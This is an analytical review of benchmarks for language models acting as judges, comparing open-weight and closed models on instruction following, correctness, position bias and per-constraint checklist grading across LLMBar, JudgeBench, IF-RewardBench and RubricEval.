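*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, which supplied the instruction-following pairs in JUDGE-BENCH. Of its 419 pairs, the 100 natural ones come from older preference datasets, and the researchers rewrote or threw out every pair whose label was only a matter of taste. In one pair they threw out, the instruction was to write a yes-or-no question. One response asked about lunch and the other about a meeting, and the question about lunch was originally labeled as better.

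The other 319 pairs are adversarial. One instruction reads "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4." The good response is just "96". The bad one explains in full sentences how to find the surface area of any cube and gives the formula 6s², but never calculates the answer. It looks more helpful, and it would be a fine response to a different instruction.

Zeng and colleagues searched the same dataset for a similar instruction, found one asking how to calculate the surface area of a cube, and reused its answer as the bad response. A weaker model wrote the good response, so that it would usually look less polished. In this case the weaker model answered 144, and the researchers corrected it. They made 134 pairs this way. For 92 more, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction. For another 47, GPT-4 wrote a response that only seemed helpful. The researchers wrote the last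 46 by hand.

To keep only the hard cases, the researchers then had four judges based on ChatGPT label each candidate pair in both orders. They dropped a pair if most of its eight labels were right, and checked the remaining pairs by hand. Experts who had not helped to build the pairs agreed with each other on 94% of a sample of 80.

The table shows accuracy in 2023, averaged over both orders. The adversarial scores are averages of the four groups of pairs.

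| Judge | Access | Natural, plain prompt | Adversarial, plain prompt | Adversarial, best prompt tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 93.5% | 73.1% | 82.8% |
| PaLM 2 | Closed | 82.0% | 60.7% | 69.5% |
| Falcon 180B | Open-weight | 76.0% | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | Open-weight | 77.0% | 32.6% | 43.4% |
| ChatGPT | Closed | 79.0% | 32.0% | 38.9% |

GPT-4 led Llama 2 70B by about 17 points on the natural pairs and by 40 on the adversarial ones, so an evaluator choosing a judge in 2023 had good reason to pay for GPT-4. ChatGPT, also a closed model, did no better than Llama 2, so the main divide at the time was between GPT-4 and nearly every other model.

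GPT-4 judged best when the prompt asked it to prioritize how well a response followed the instruction over its other qualities, to write a few questions about what the instruction required, and to write its own response for reference. It did worse when asked only to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. With the rule about prioritizing the instruction already in the prompt, adding this request lowered its adversarial score from 80.8% to 76.6%. In its explanations, GPT-4 often focused on the attractive qualities of the bad response.

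A side experiment shows how much a judge can gain by working out the answer itself. The pairs contained sums in base 9, and the bad response gave the base-10 answer. GPT-4 chose correctly 21.3% of the time with the rules alone, and 93.5% when it first wrote its own questions and reference answer. The same method barely helped with 89 pairs about exact wording, such as using exactly 23 words or avoiding the letter "f", where GPT-4 reached only 55.6%.

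### How a judge scores below chance

Each pair appears in both orders, so a judge that always chooses the response shown first scores 50%, the same as guessing. Falcon's score comes mostly from choosing by position. On the adversarial pairs, it chose the same response in both orders only 40% of the time, which fell to 12% when the prompt asked for an explanation.

Llama 2 70B is a different case. It chose the same response in both orders about 75% of the time, and usually it was the wrong one. It could tell the responses apart but was rewarding the wrong quality. A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose a judge notices the broken instruction in a fraction q of pairs, and otherwise picks the more attractive response. If the better response is also the more attractive one in a fraction s of pairs, the judge's accuracy is:

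a = q + (1 − q) × s

On ordinary data, where good responses usually look good as well, s might be 0.7, and a judge with q = 0.3 would score 79%. On adversarial data, s might be 0.05, and the same judge would score about 34%. The values of q and s are invented, but the resulting scores are close to Llama 2 70B's actual scores. That model's score on ordinary data was respectable mainly because the better response usually looked better too.

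ChatGPT scored low partly because the filter removed pairs that it judged correctly. The filter did not use Llama 2, so Llama 2 probably scored low because it favors the same kinds of text as ChatGPT.

### Thirty-eight models on four datasets

A year later, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *REIFE*, with 13 models they classed as proprietary and 25 they classed as open-source. They used both parts of LLMBar, 200 pairs from MT-Bench, and 411 pairs from InstruSum on which all the annotators agreed. Each InstruSum response summarises an article according to a specific request. Every model got the same short prompt, which asked only for a verdict, and the scores again average both orders.

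| Judge | Access | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Closed | 97.5% | 84.5% | 79.8% | 81.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | 94.0% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Closed | 95.5% | 79.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open-weight | 90.5% | 79.3% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 82.9% |
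| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 91.0% | 81.2% | 78.5% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open-weight | 90.5% | 67.7% | 82.5% | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Open-weight | 80.5% | 58.9% | 73.0% | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 82.5% | 36.4% | 72.8% | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Open-weight | 80.0% | 32.4% | 72.2% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Open-weight | 64.5% | 48.0% | 66.3% | 60.6% | 59.8% |

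By autumn 2024, the best open model was about one point behind the best closed one and level with the version of GPT-4 that had set the standard. The improvement was clearest on the adversarial pairs, where Llama 2 70B scored 32.4%, Llama 3 70B 72.7% and Llama 3.1 70B 79.3%, all within about a year. Small open models remained far behind, and neither of the two fine-tuned judges in the study matched the best general models.

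Qwen2.5 72B had the highest MT-Bench score of all 38 models, but it scored 17 points below GPT-4o on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. An evaluator who picked a judge by its agreement with general preferences, using MT-Bench alone, could easily have chosen one that prefers a polished response to one that follows the instructions.

Liu and colleagues also compared their short prompt with the longer ones from the benchmarks AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, which uses difficult requests from real users. The longer prompts did worse overall with both GPT-4o and the open models.

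| Prompt | GPT-4o on LLMBar adversarial | GPT-4o on MT-Bench | GPT-4o, average of four datasets | 25 open models, average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 84.5% | 79.8% | 85.7% | 66.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 78.8% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 64.8% |
| WildBench | 75.5% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 64.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 70.2% | 83.7% | 81.1% | 59.4% |

On MT-Bench, by contrast, all three benchmark prompts with GPT-4o agreed better with general preferences than the short prompt did, though they agreed much worse with the adversarial labels. The short prompt also had an advantage because LLMBar's makers had designed it for judging instruction following. The result therefore does not show that long prompts are bad in general. It does suggest that a prompt for checking whether a response followed its instruction should ask about that specifically, rather than about overall quality.

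More complicated procedures rarely helped either. Liu and colleagues tried 15 of them on the 25 open models. The best, in which the judge analyses each response separately before comparing them, raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 67.9%, with most of the gain on the adversarial pairs. Simulated debates between several judges lowered average accuracy to about 62%. The choice of procedure hardly affected which models were best, as the ranking with the short prompt had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking averaged over all 15.

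Asking for reasoning before the verdict made little difference on the adversarial pairs, where average accuracy was 53.6% with reasoning and 53.5% without. This casts doubt on Llama 3.1 70B's jump to a kappa of 0.92, or roughly 96% accuracy, in JUDGE-BENCH. No open model in Liu and colleagues' test, including Llama 3.1 70B, scored above 82.8% when it had to reason first. The prompts differed, so the earlier result may be real, but the effect does not seem to be general.

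### Judging whether an answer is correct

A response can follow its instruction and still be wrong. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can recognise the correct answer to a hard question. It has 350 pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. The questions come from existing tests whose answers a program can check. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Both responses in a pair therefore come from the same model and have much the same style, so the judge must rely mostly on their content.

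Tan and colleagues showed each judge every pair of responses in both orders and gave credit only if the two verdicts together favoured the correct response. Contradictory verdicts counted as wrong, so a judge that flipped a coin each time would score 25%. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, more than twice that, although Tan and colleagues describe its result as only slightly better than guessing.

Llama 3.1 405B scored 56.9%, Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%. Models that reason at length did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 reached 73.1%, close to OpenAI's o1-preview at 75.4%. On this evidence, reasoning at length mattered more than whether the weights were public.

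The test is harder for GPT-4o than for other models because the pairs consist of GPT-4o's own mistakes. When the researchers rebuilt the test from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. A close result between GPT-4o and an open model on the original pairs therefore slightly overstates how well the open model judges compared with GPT-4o.

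Judges were about as good at choosing the right answer as at producing one. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the questions correctly on its own, almost the same as its score as a judge. It was better at solving than judging in programming, where it solved 73.8% of the problems but judged only 59.5% of the pairs correctly. In mathematics it was better at judging, with 58.9% of the problems solved and 75.0% of the pairs judged correctly. Errors in a mathematical argument seem easier to spot than errors in code.

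### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested judges on both preference and correctness. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 judges, 13 closed and 8 open-weight, on 2,391 human comparisons from MT-Bench, on JudgeBench, and on 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of better and worse responses covering chat, safety and reasoning. They measured agreement from a single verdict per pair, unlike Tan and colleagues, so the two sets of JudgeBench scores are not comparable. The table gives Cohen's kappa for 12 of the judges. The last column shows position bias on MT-Bench, measured as how far the share of verdicts for the first response was from one half.

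| Judge | Access | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.038 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 0.461 | 0.720 | 0.873 | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open-weight | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 | 0.020 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 | 0.037 |
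| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3 8B | Open-weight | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.192 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.057 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open-weight | 0.392 | 0.271 | 0.679 | 0.058 |

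All 21 judges score between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with preferences, but between 0.27 and 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench, nearly as good as Claude Opus 4.6, but twentieth on JudgeBench.

The three best judges on JudgeBench are closed (the third is Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a score of 0.782), and the next three are open-weight. The best open judge, Kimi K2.5, gets 86% of its verdicts right, compared with 96% for the best closed judge, but it still does better than most of the closed judges.

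### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench amounts to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels (first response, second response and tie). But with chance agreement of one third, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, so something else must be lowering it.

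The likely cause is ties. The agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, and the kappa apparently includes them. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, drew a sample of 400 MT-Bench comparisons, of which 87 were ties. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 85% of the other 313 and never calls a tie itself. It is then right on 66.5% of all 400. If it chooses each position half the time, and people do too when they pick a winner, chance agreement is about 39%, and kappa is:

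κ = (0.665 − 0.391) / (1 − 0.391) ≈ 0.45

That is very close to the published values. The same judge would have a kappa of 0.70 on the untied comparisons alone. In this example, correcting for chance takes away 15 points and including the ties takes away another 25. Norman and colleagues are right that raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is, but most of the drop they report on MT-Bench probably comes from judges failing to call ties when people did. Whether that matters depends on the use, and it matters little to someone who wants to know which of two clearly different responses is better.

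The top of the JudgeBench ranking has a smaller inconsistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest raw agreement, 96.4%, which should give a kappa of about 0.93 if the two labels are equally common, but its published kappa is 0.841. One measure may have left out verdicts that the other counted as errors. The order of Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore uncertain, though both clearly outperform the open judges on either measure.

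### Stable judges can still be biased

Both open and closed models were among the judges with the least and the most position bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is closed, had the lowest bias, at 0.002, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 tied with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004. The four worst were Qwen3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4, two open and two closed. The average was 0.064 for the open judges and 0.040 for the closed ones, but without Qwen3 8B the open average falls to 0.046.

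A low bias figure can be misleading, because preferences for the first response on some pairs cancel out preferences for the second on others. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the responses changed. This flip rate is more useful than the bias figure to anyone who plans to show each pair only once.

Judges also differ in how often they flip, which the bias figures do not show. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their verdicts on about 2% of pairs. The steadiest open judge, gpt-oss-120b, did so on 11.5%, compared with 12.1% for Kimi K2.5 and 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. Two other closed judges flipped more often than Gemini and Claude: GPT-5.4 was close to the best open judges at 10.5%, and GPT-4o mini had the highest rate at 38.0%. Most judges flipped more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, perhaps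 because position matters most when a judge cannot tell which answer is right.

Repeating the same test does not expose position bias. Norman and colleagues ran most of the judges three to five times on identical inputs and measured how consistent each one's verdicts were, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qwen3 8B had the highest consistency on MT-Bench, 0.992, but also the worst position bias of all 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-highest consistency, 0.988, and the second-worst bias. A judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly consistent regardless of the responses' quality, and its bias would show only when their order was reversed.

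### Changing the settings changes the winner

Norman and colleagues found that the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored higher than GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, but the comparison was uneven because they turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning mode but not gpt-oss-120b's. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran both models at a low reasoning setting on the same 350 pairs and got the opposite order, with GPT-5.4 right on 90.9% and gpt-oss-120b on 71.1%. Kimi K2.5's lead over GPT-5.4 in Norman and colleagues' results is harder to dismiss, because they turned off reasoning for both models.

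The other open models in the study by Li and colleagues were also well behind the closed ones on JudgeBench. Qwen3.5 27B scored 77.4% without reasoning, while two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 93.1% at the low setting. On RewardBench, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-6 Astra differed by only 2.4 points.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results. On a small held-out part of JudgeBench, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 93.5%, Qwen3.6 27B 90.9% and Gemma 4 31B 88.3%. Li and colleagues had measured Qwen3.6 27B at 72.3%. Some of that 19-point difference may come from the small sample and from failed calls to the model, which Li and colleagues counted as errors. Li and colleagues also asked for a verdict and probabilities with no explanation, which gives a model less room to work out the answer. JudgeBench scores are therefore of little use for comparing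 open and closed models unless the reasoning setting and prompt are also reported.

Wrong labels do not explain the large gaps on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues mainly studied JEV, a closed service that returns a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. A member of their team rechecked the cases where JEV and GPT-6 Astra disagreed, without seeing the labels or the judges' outputs. Of 69 disputed JudgeBench pairs, the reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, and could not decide on 11. On RewardBench, both judges had scored 92.5%, but the recheck of a sample put GPT-6 about three points ahead, so a test with supposedly fixed answers can hide a real difference.

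### What a choice between two responses leaves out

LLMBar now has little room to separate the best judges. In Subramanian's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.4% with its reasoning mode on and GPT-5.6 scored 89.6%, while the experts had agreed on only 94% of the pairs. The open-weight Qwen3.5 4B reached 84.7% with reasoning, about the level of the original GPT-4, though Subramanian showed it each pair in only one order. It can run on a laptop, but slowly, taking about two minutes per verdict on JudgeBench. LLMBar can still identify a weak judge, but a difference of two or three points between strong ones may reflect only a few debatable pairs.

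LLMBar has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen its pairs in training. Tan and colleagues suspected that this had happened with RewardBench's reasoning questions, on which the best model had already reached 97% in 2024. LLMBar's adversarial pairs also target the weaknesses ChatGPT had in 2023. A newer judge may lack those weaknesses and have others that nobody has built pairs to test.

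The format is easier than most real grading. One response is always better, so a judge never has to recognise that both are acceptable or that both have failed. LLMBar's texts are short (responses in the adversarial part average about 100 words), and no pair involves a longer conversation. A judge can also pick the right response without knowing what is wrong with the other one. If an instruction contains five requirements and each response breaks a different one, a developer cannot tell what to fix from a verdict of "A" or "B". Judges in IF-RewardBench therefore give a separate verdict on every requirement.

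## Checking a response against each requirement in its instruction

Separate verdicts on each requirement show which mistakes a judge makes. In IF-RewardBench, which Wen and colleagues published in March 2026, open and closed judges were almost equally good at recognising the constraints a response had followed, but the open ones missed many more violations. One open model does better on RubricEval, a benchmark from the same month, though that benchmark's labels come from other language models. Tests of newer models show a smaller gap between open and closed judges.

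### Turning an instruction into a checklist and a score

The first step is to list what the instruction requires. IF-RewardBench has a checklist for each of its 842 instructions. A language model drafted the checklists that the source did not already supply, and people then corrected all of them. Each item had to state one requirement and make sense on its own. Background information and phrases such as "satisfy the following requirements" did not count as constraints. The checklist also had to leave out requests that no longer applied. If a user asks for a formal tone in one message and a casual tone two messages later, only the casual tone belongs on the list.

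Of the instructions, 393 are single requests and 202 come at the end of a conversation. The other 247 include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user writes anything.

Sixteen models wrote the 6,011 responses. All the responses to a given instruction come from the same model, so a judge can't rely much on differences in style. If the source supplied a program for checking a constraint, the program was used. For the other constraints, two people labelled every response independently, and an inspector rechecked all their disagreements and about a third of the other responses.

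Wen and colleagues then had two annotators check every preference derived from these labels, and kept only the 71.2% that both accepted. The rejected pairs included some in which both responses broke a word limit but the one ranked worse broke it by less. The remaining 9,145 preferences are easier to defend than the choices developers face in practice, which include unclear pairs.

The usual score, the share of constraints followed, gives partial credit. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, a test of conversations with several constraints, use a stricter one as their main measure:

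pass = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Each v is 1 if the response meets that constraint and 0 otherwise, so a single violation makes the product 0. The kettle description's score falls from 0.5 to 0.

### Open judges missed more violations

The judges in IF-RewardBench saw the checklist and gave all their verdicts in one output, with an explanation for each. The prompt told them to accept a constraint only if the response met every part of it. For comparison, people who had not helped make the labels did the same task. The table gives averages over the three kinds of instruction.

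| Judge | Access | F1 for "followed" | F1 for "violated" | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 |
| GLM-4.6 | Open-weight | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
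| QwQ-32B | Open-weight | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.356 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open-weight | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |

GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was the best open judge, but all four closed judges did better, including the small GPT-5 mini. Even Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than people.

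These judges have similar F1 scores on followed constraints. Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.6 differ by 0.029 on followed constraints and by 0.150 on violated ones. Llama 3.3 70B's F1 of 0.845 on followed constraints is about what a judge would get by always answering "followed".

An F1 score mixes missed violations with false alarms, but the two F1 scores and the share of followed constraints are enough to estimate each of them. Let P be the F1 score for "followed", V the F1 score for "violated" and e the share of all verdicts that are wrong. Rearranging the formula for F1 shows that correct "followed" verdicts make up e × P / 2(1 − P) of the total, and correct "violated" verdicts make up e × V / 2(1 − V). These two shares and e must add up to 1:

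e × [1 + P / 2(1 − P) + V / 2(1 − V)] = 1

For GLM-4.6 this is e × (1 + 3.67 + 0.57) = 1, so about 19% of its verdicts are wrong. Its correct "violated" verdicts are 0.57 × 0.19, or 10.8% of the total. Real violations are 25.4%, so GLM-4.6 found about 43% of them. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3.2 found 37%, GPT-5.1 54%, Gemini 3 Pro 60% and people 68%. False alarm rates differ much less. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly reported a violation for about 4% of followed constraints, Gemini 3 Pro for 5%, GLM-4.6 for 6% and GPT-5.1 for 8%.

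These estimates are rough because Wen and colleagues averaged F1 scores calculated for each instruction, whereas the formula pools all the labels. Still, the differences in missed violations are large and fit other evidence. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) studied whether models keep to constraints while developing proposals over several turns. On 486 constraint checks labelled by both people and a judge, people marked 12.6% of the constraints as not satisfied, while the judge marked only 5.3%. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), which adds a "partial" verdict, also found judges less reliable on the rarer "partial" and "no" labels.

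### How a lenient judge loses the ranking

Suppose the kettle instruction has four constraints: at most 50 words, no price, a warm tone and a question at the end. Response A follows all four. Response B is stiff but follows the other three. Response C is also stiff, and it gives the price. The correct ranking is A, B, C. Of the twelve correct labels, nine are "followed" and three are "violated", roughly the same proportions as in IF-RewardBench.

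| Response | Constraints violated | True score | Judge that misses both tone violations | Judge that misses both violations in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | Tone | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| C | Tone, price | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A judge that is too lenient about tone gets ten of the twelve labels right. Its F1 is 0.90 for "followed" and 0.50 for "violated", close to GLM-4.6's scores. It ties A with B but still ranks C last, so its tau-b is 2 / √(2 × 3), or 0.82.

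The judge in the last column also gets ten labels right and has the same F1 scores, but it ties A with C and puts C above B. One pair is in the right order, one is reversed and one is tied, so tau-b is 0. Missed violations distort the ranking less when the judge misses the same kind in every response. A judge that missed all three violations would give every response a perfect score and could not rank them.

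In training, a tie between A and B means the model gets no reward for the warmer tone. A tie matters less to someone who only wants to pick one good response. Wen and colleagues tested this kind of selection on 300 new instructions with eight responses each, and people checked the response that each judge picked. With a checklist, Gemini 3 Flash picked responses that followed 85.1% of their constraints on average, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5 mini, 82.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 81.7% for GLM-4.6. Llama 3.1 8B reached 81.1%, although its rankings in the main test were barely better than random.

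Several judges picked slightly better responses when they compared pairs without a checklist. GLM-4.6 rose to 83.7% and GPT-5 mini to 85.7%. Ties between checklist scores may explain this, because when a judge gave several responses the top score, the researchers used the average quality of those responses.

### Obvious and subtle violations

The judges in IF-RewardBench did best on requirements about numbers and formats. They did worst on style, such as a request for magical realism, and on what Wen and colleagues call situation constraints, such as answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. The gap between judges and people was also widest on these two types. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may not suit such constraints, since a response can sound partly like Churchill.

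Constraints that depend on each other are harder to check than independent ones. An instruction might ask for a description of a painting in English if the painting shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The judge has to determine whether the painting shows an animal before it can check the language. Rankings also became less accurate with longer checklists, with conversations of four or more turns, and with responses from stronger models, whose mistakes are fewer and probably less obvious.

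Open judges can be very good at spotting plain violations. For *SEQUOR* (2026), Canaverde, Alves and colleagues took 500 task-constraint pairs and had closed models write two answers for each, one meant to obey the constraint and one meant to break it. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b caught 98.8% of the violations, GLM-4.7 98.6% and Qwen3 235B 98.1%. The judges more often made the opposite mistake, failing 11.5%, 8.9% and 15.1% respectively of the answers written to comply. Some of those answers may have broken the constraint, because the researchers checked only part of the set by hand.

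That is almost the reverse of the pattern in IF-RewardBench, but the task was much easier because the judges had only one constraint to check and the violations were deliberate. A filter had also removed constraints on which gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3 235B often disagreed, so most vague constraints were gone before the same models were tested. Open judges seem to recognise a clear violation when they look for it, but they often overlook accidental or partial ones in a longer checklist.

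False alarms can still cause many good responses to fail under all-or-nothing scoring. If a judge wrongly fails 11.5% of the constraints that responses follow, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass a response that follows all five constraints in an instruction only 54% of the time (0.885⁵).

Evaluators can check word counts, required phrases and simple layouts with a program instead of an open or closed model, as Xu and colleagues recommend. This is harder when an instruction asks for, say, ten titles of at most eight words each, because the program has to find the titles before it can count their words.

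### What happens without a checklist

Wen and colleagues also showed judges pairs of responses without a checklist, so each judge had to find the constraints itself. The table gives tau-b with the checklist, then without it.

| Judge | Access | Single requests | Conversations | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 0.561 → 0.589 | 0.599 → 0.460 | 0.555 → 0.489 | 0.572 → 0.513 |
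| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 0.523 → 0.521 | 0.510 → 0.438 | 0.523 → 0.410 | 0.519 → 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight | 0.359 → 0.397 | 0.412 → 0.257 | 0.415 → 0.208 | 0.395 → 0.288 |
| GLM-4.6 | Open-weight | 0.429 → 0.359 | 0.428 → 0.263 | 0.409 → 0.189 | 0.422 → 0.270 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 0.202 → 0.098 | 0.214 → 0.127 | 0.296 → −0.062 | 0.238 → 0.054 |

All five averages fell without the checklist, and they fell more for the open judges than for the closed ones. On single requests, though, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better without it. The format also changed from separate verdicts to comparisons, so the missing checklist may not be the only cause of the drop.

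In conversations, a judge must keep track of earlier requests and determine which ones still apply. When there is a system prompt, the judge must also determine whether it takes priority over the user's request. In one example, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The benchmark treats the system prompt as binding, but the comparison prompt did not include this rule. On the 50 instructions from a source with many such conflicts, GLM-4.6 had a tau-b of −0.568 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had −0.474, which means they usually ranked the response that obeyed the user higher. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.161 and GPT-5 mini scored 0.211.

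These 50 instructions account for much of the open judges' poor result on system prompts. If every instruction counts equally, both GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 would score about 0.38 on the other 197. Stating in the grading prompt which instructions take priority might therefore recover a good part of the loss. A checklist removes the conflict because it contains only the requirements that apply.

### How RubricEval made its labels

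In *RUBRICEVAL* (2026), Pan, Lin and colleagues had judges check responses against one constraint at a time. The benchmark has 3,486 such checks. The instructions and constraints come from existing benchmarks, and nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters wrote the responses.

Language models also supplied nearly all the labels. Four base judges, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2, first graded each response against its whole checklist, and the researchers discarded every constraint on which all four agreed. The same four models then judged the remaining constraints one at a time. Where they now agreed, their shared verdict became the label, which produced 2,034 "easy" items. Where they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' explanations and gave their own verdicts. The researchers kept the 1,452 items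 on which these two agreed as "hard" items and dropped the rest.

Two people checked a random sample of 160 items from both sets and agreed with 85.0% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.70. If about 15% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would score about 85%.

The table shows balanced accuracy on the hard items, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Access | Part in making the labels | Balanced accuracy |
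|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Closed | Final arbiter | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | None | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | None | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | None | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | Final arbiter | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | None | 72.3% |
| o3-mini | Closed | None | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | Open-weight | None | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | Base judge | 63.1% |
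| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight | Base judge (experimental version) | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | None | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | Base judge | 55.7% |

An item counts as hard only if the four base judges disagreed about it, which puts them at a disadvantage because at least one of them must have been wrong on each hard item. The average accuracy of those verdicts therefore can't exceed 75%, however good the models are, while other judges face no such limit. This makes gpt-oss-120b's lead over GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 weak evidence that it is the better judge. o3's first place also partly reflects agreement with its own earlier verdicts.

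The comparison with GPT-5.1 is fairer, because neither model helped to make the labels. Pan and colleagues averaged four kinds of instruction with equal weight, and gpt-oss-120b led by 3.6 points overall, but the differences within each kind were larger. On lists of constraints, conversations and system prompts, it beat GPT-5.1 by 8 to 10 points and came within about two points of Gemini 3 Pro on average. On instructions with conditions or ordered steps, it scored 61.8% and GPT-5.1 scored 74.9%. Only 110 hard items are of that kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain. On this evidence, gpt-oss-120b is a strong judge of ordinary constraints but perhaps a poor choice for conditional ones.

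The selection of items also affects which constraints look difficult. Required formats were consistently hard to check in RubricEval but among the easiest constraints to check in IF-RewardBench. Pan and colleagues had removed constraints from RubricEval when all four base judges agreed on them, which probably eliminated most of the simple format checks.

### Weighing the two benchmarks

RubricEval and IF-RewardBench disagree less than their headline results suggest. Both tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and ranked them in that order. The apparent conflict comes mostly from the other open models they chose. IF-RewardBench did not test gpt-oss-120b, the strongest open judge in RubricEval, and RubricEval did not test GLM-4.6.

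IF-RewardBench deserves more weight on the size of the gap because people made or checked its labels. It has a possible conflict of interest, since several of its authors worked at Zhipu AI, which develops GLM and paid for the computing and annotation. This is a reason for caution about GLM-4.6's narrow lead over DeepSeek-V3.2, but it barely weakens the main finding, which was unfavourable to the company's own model.

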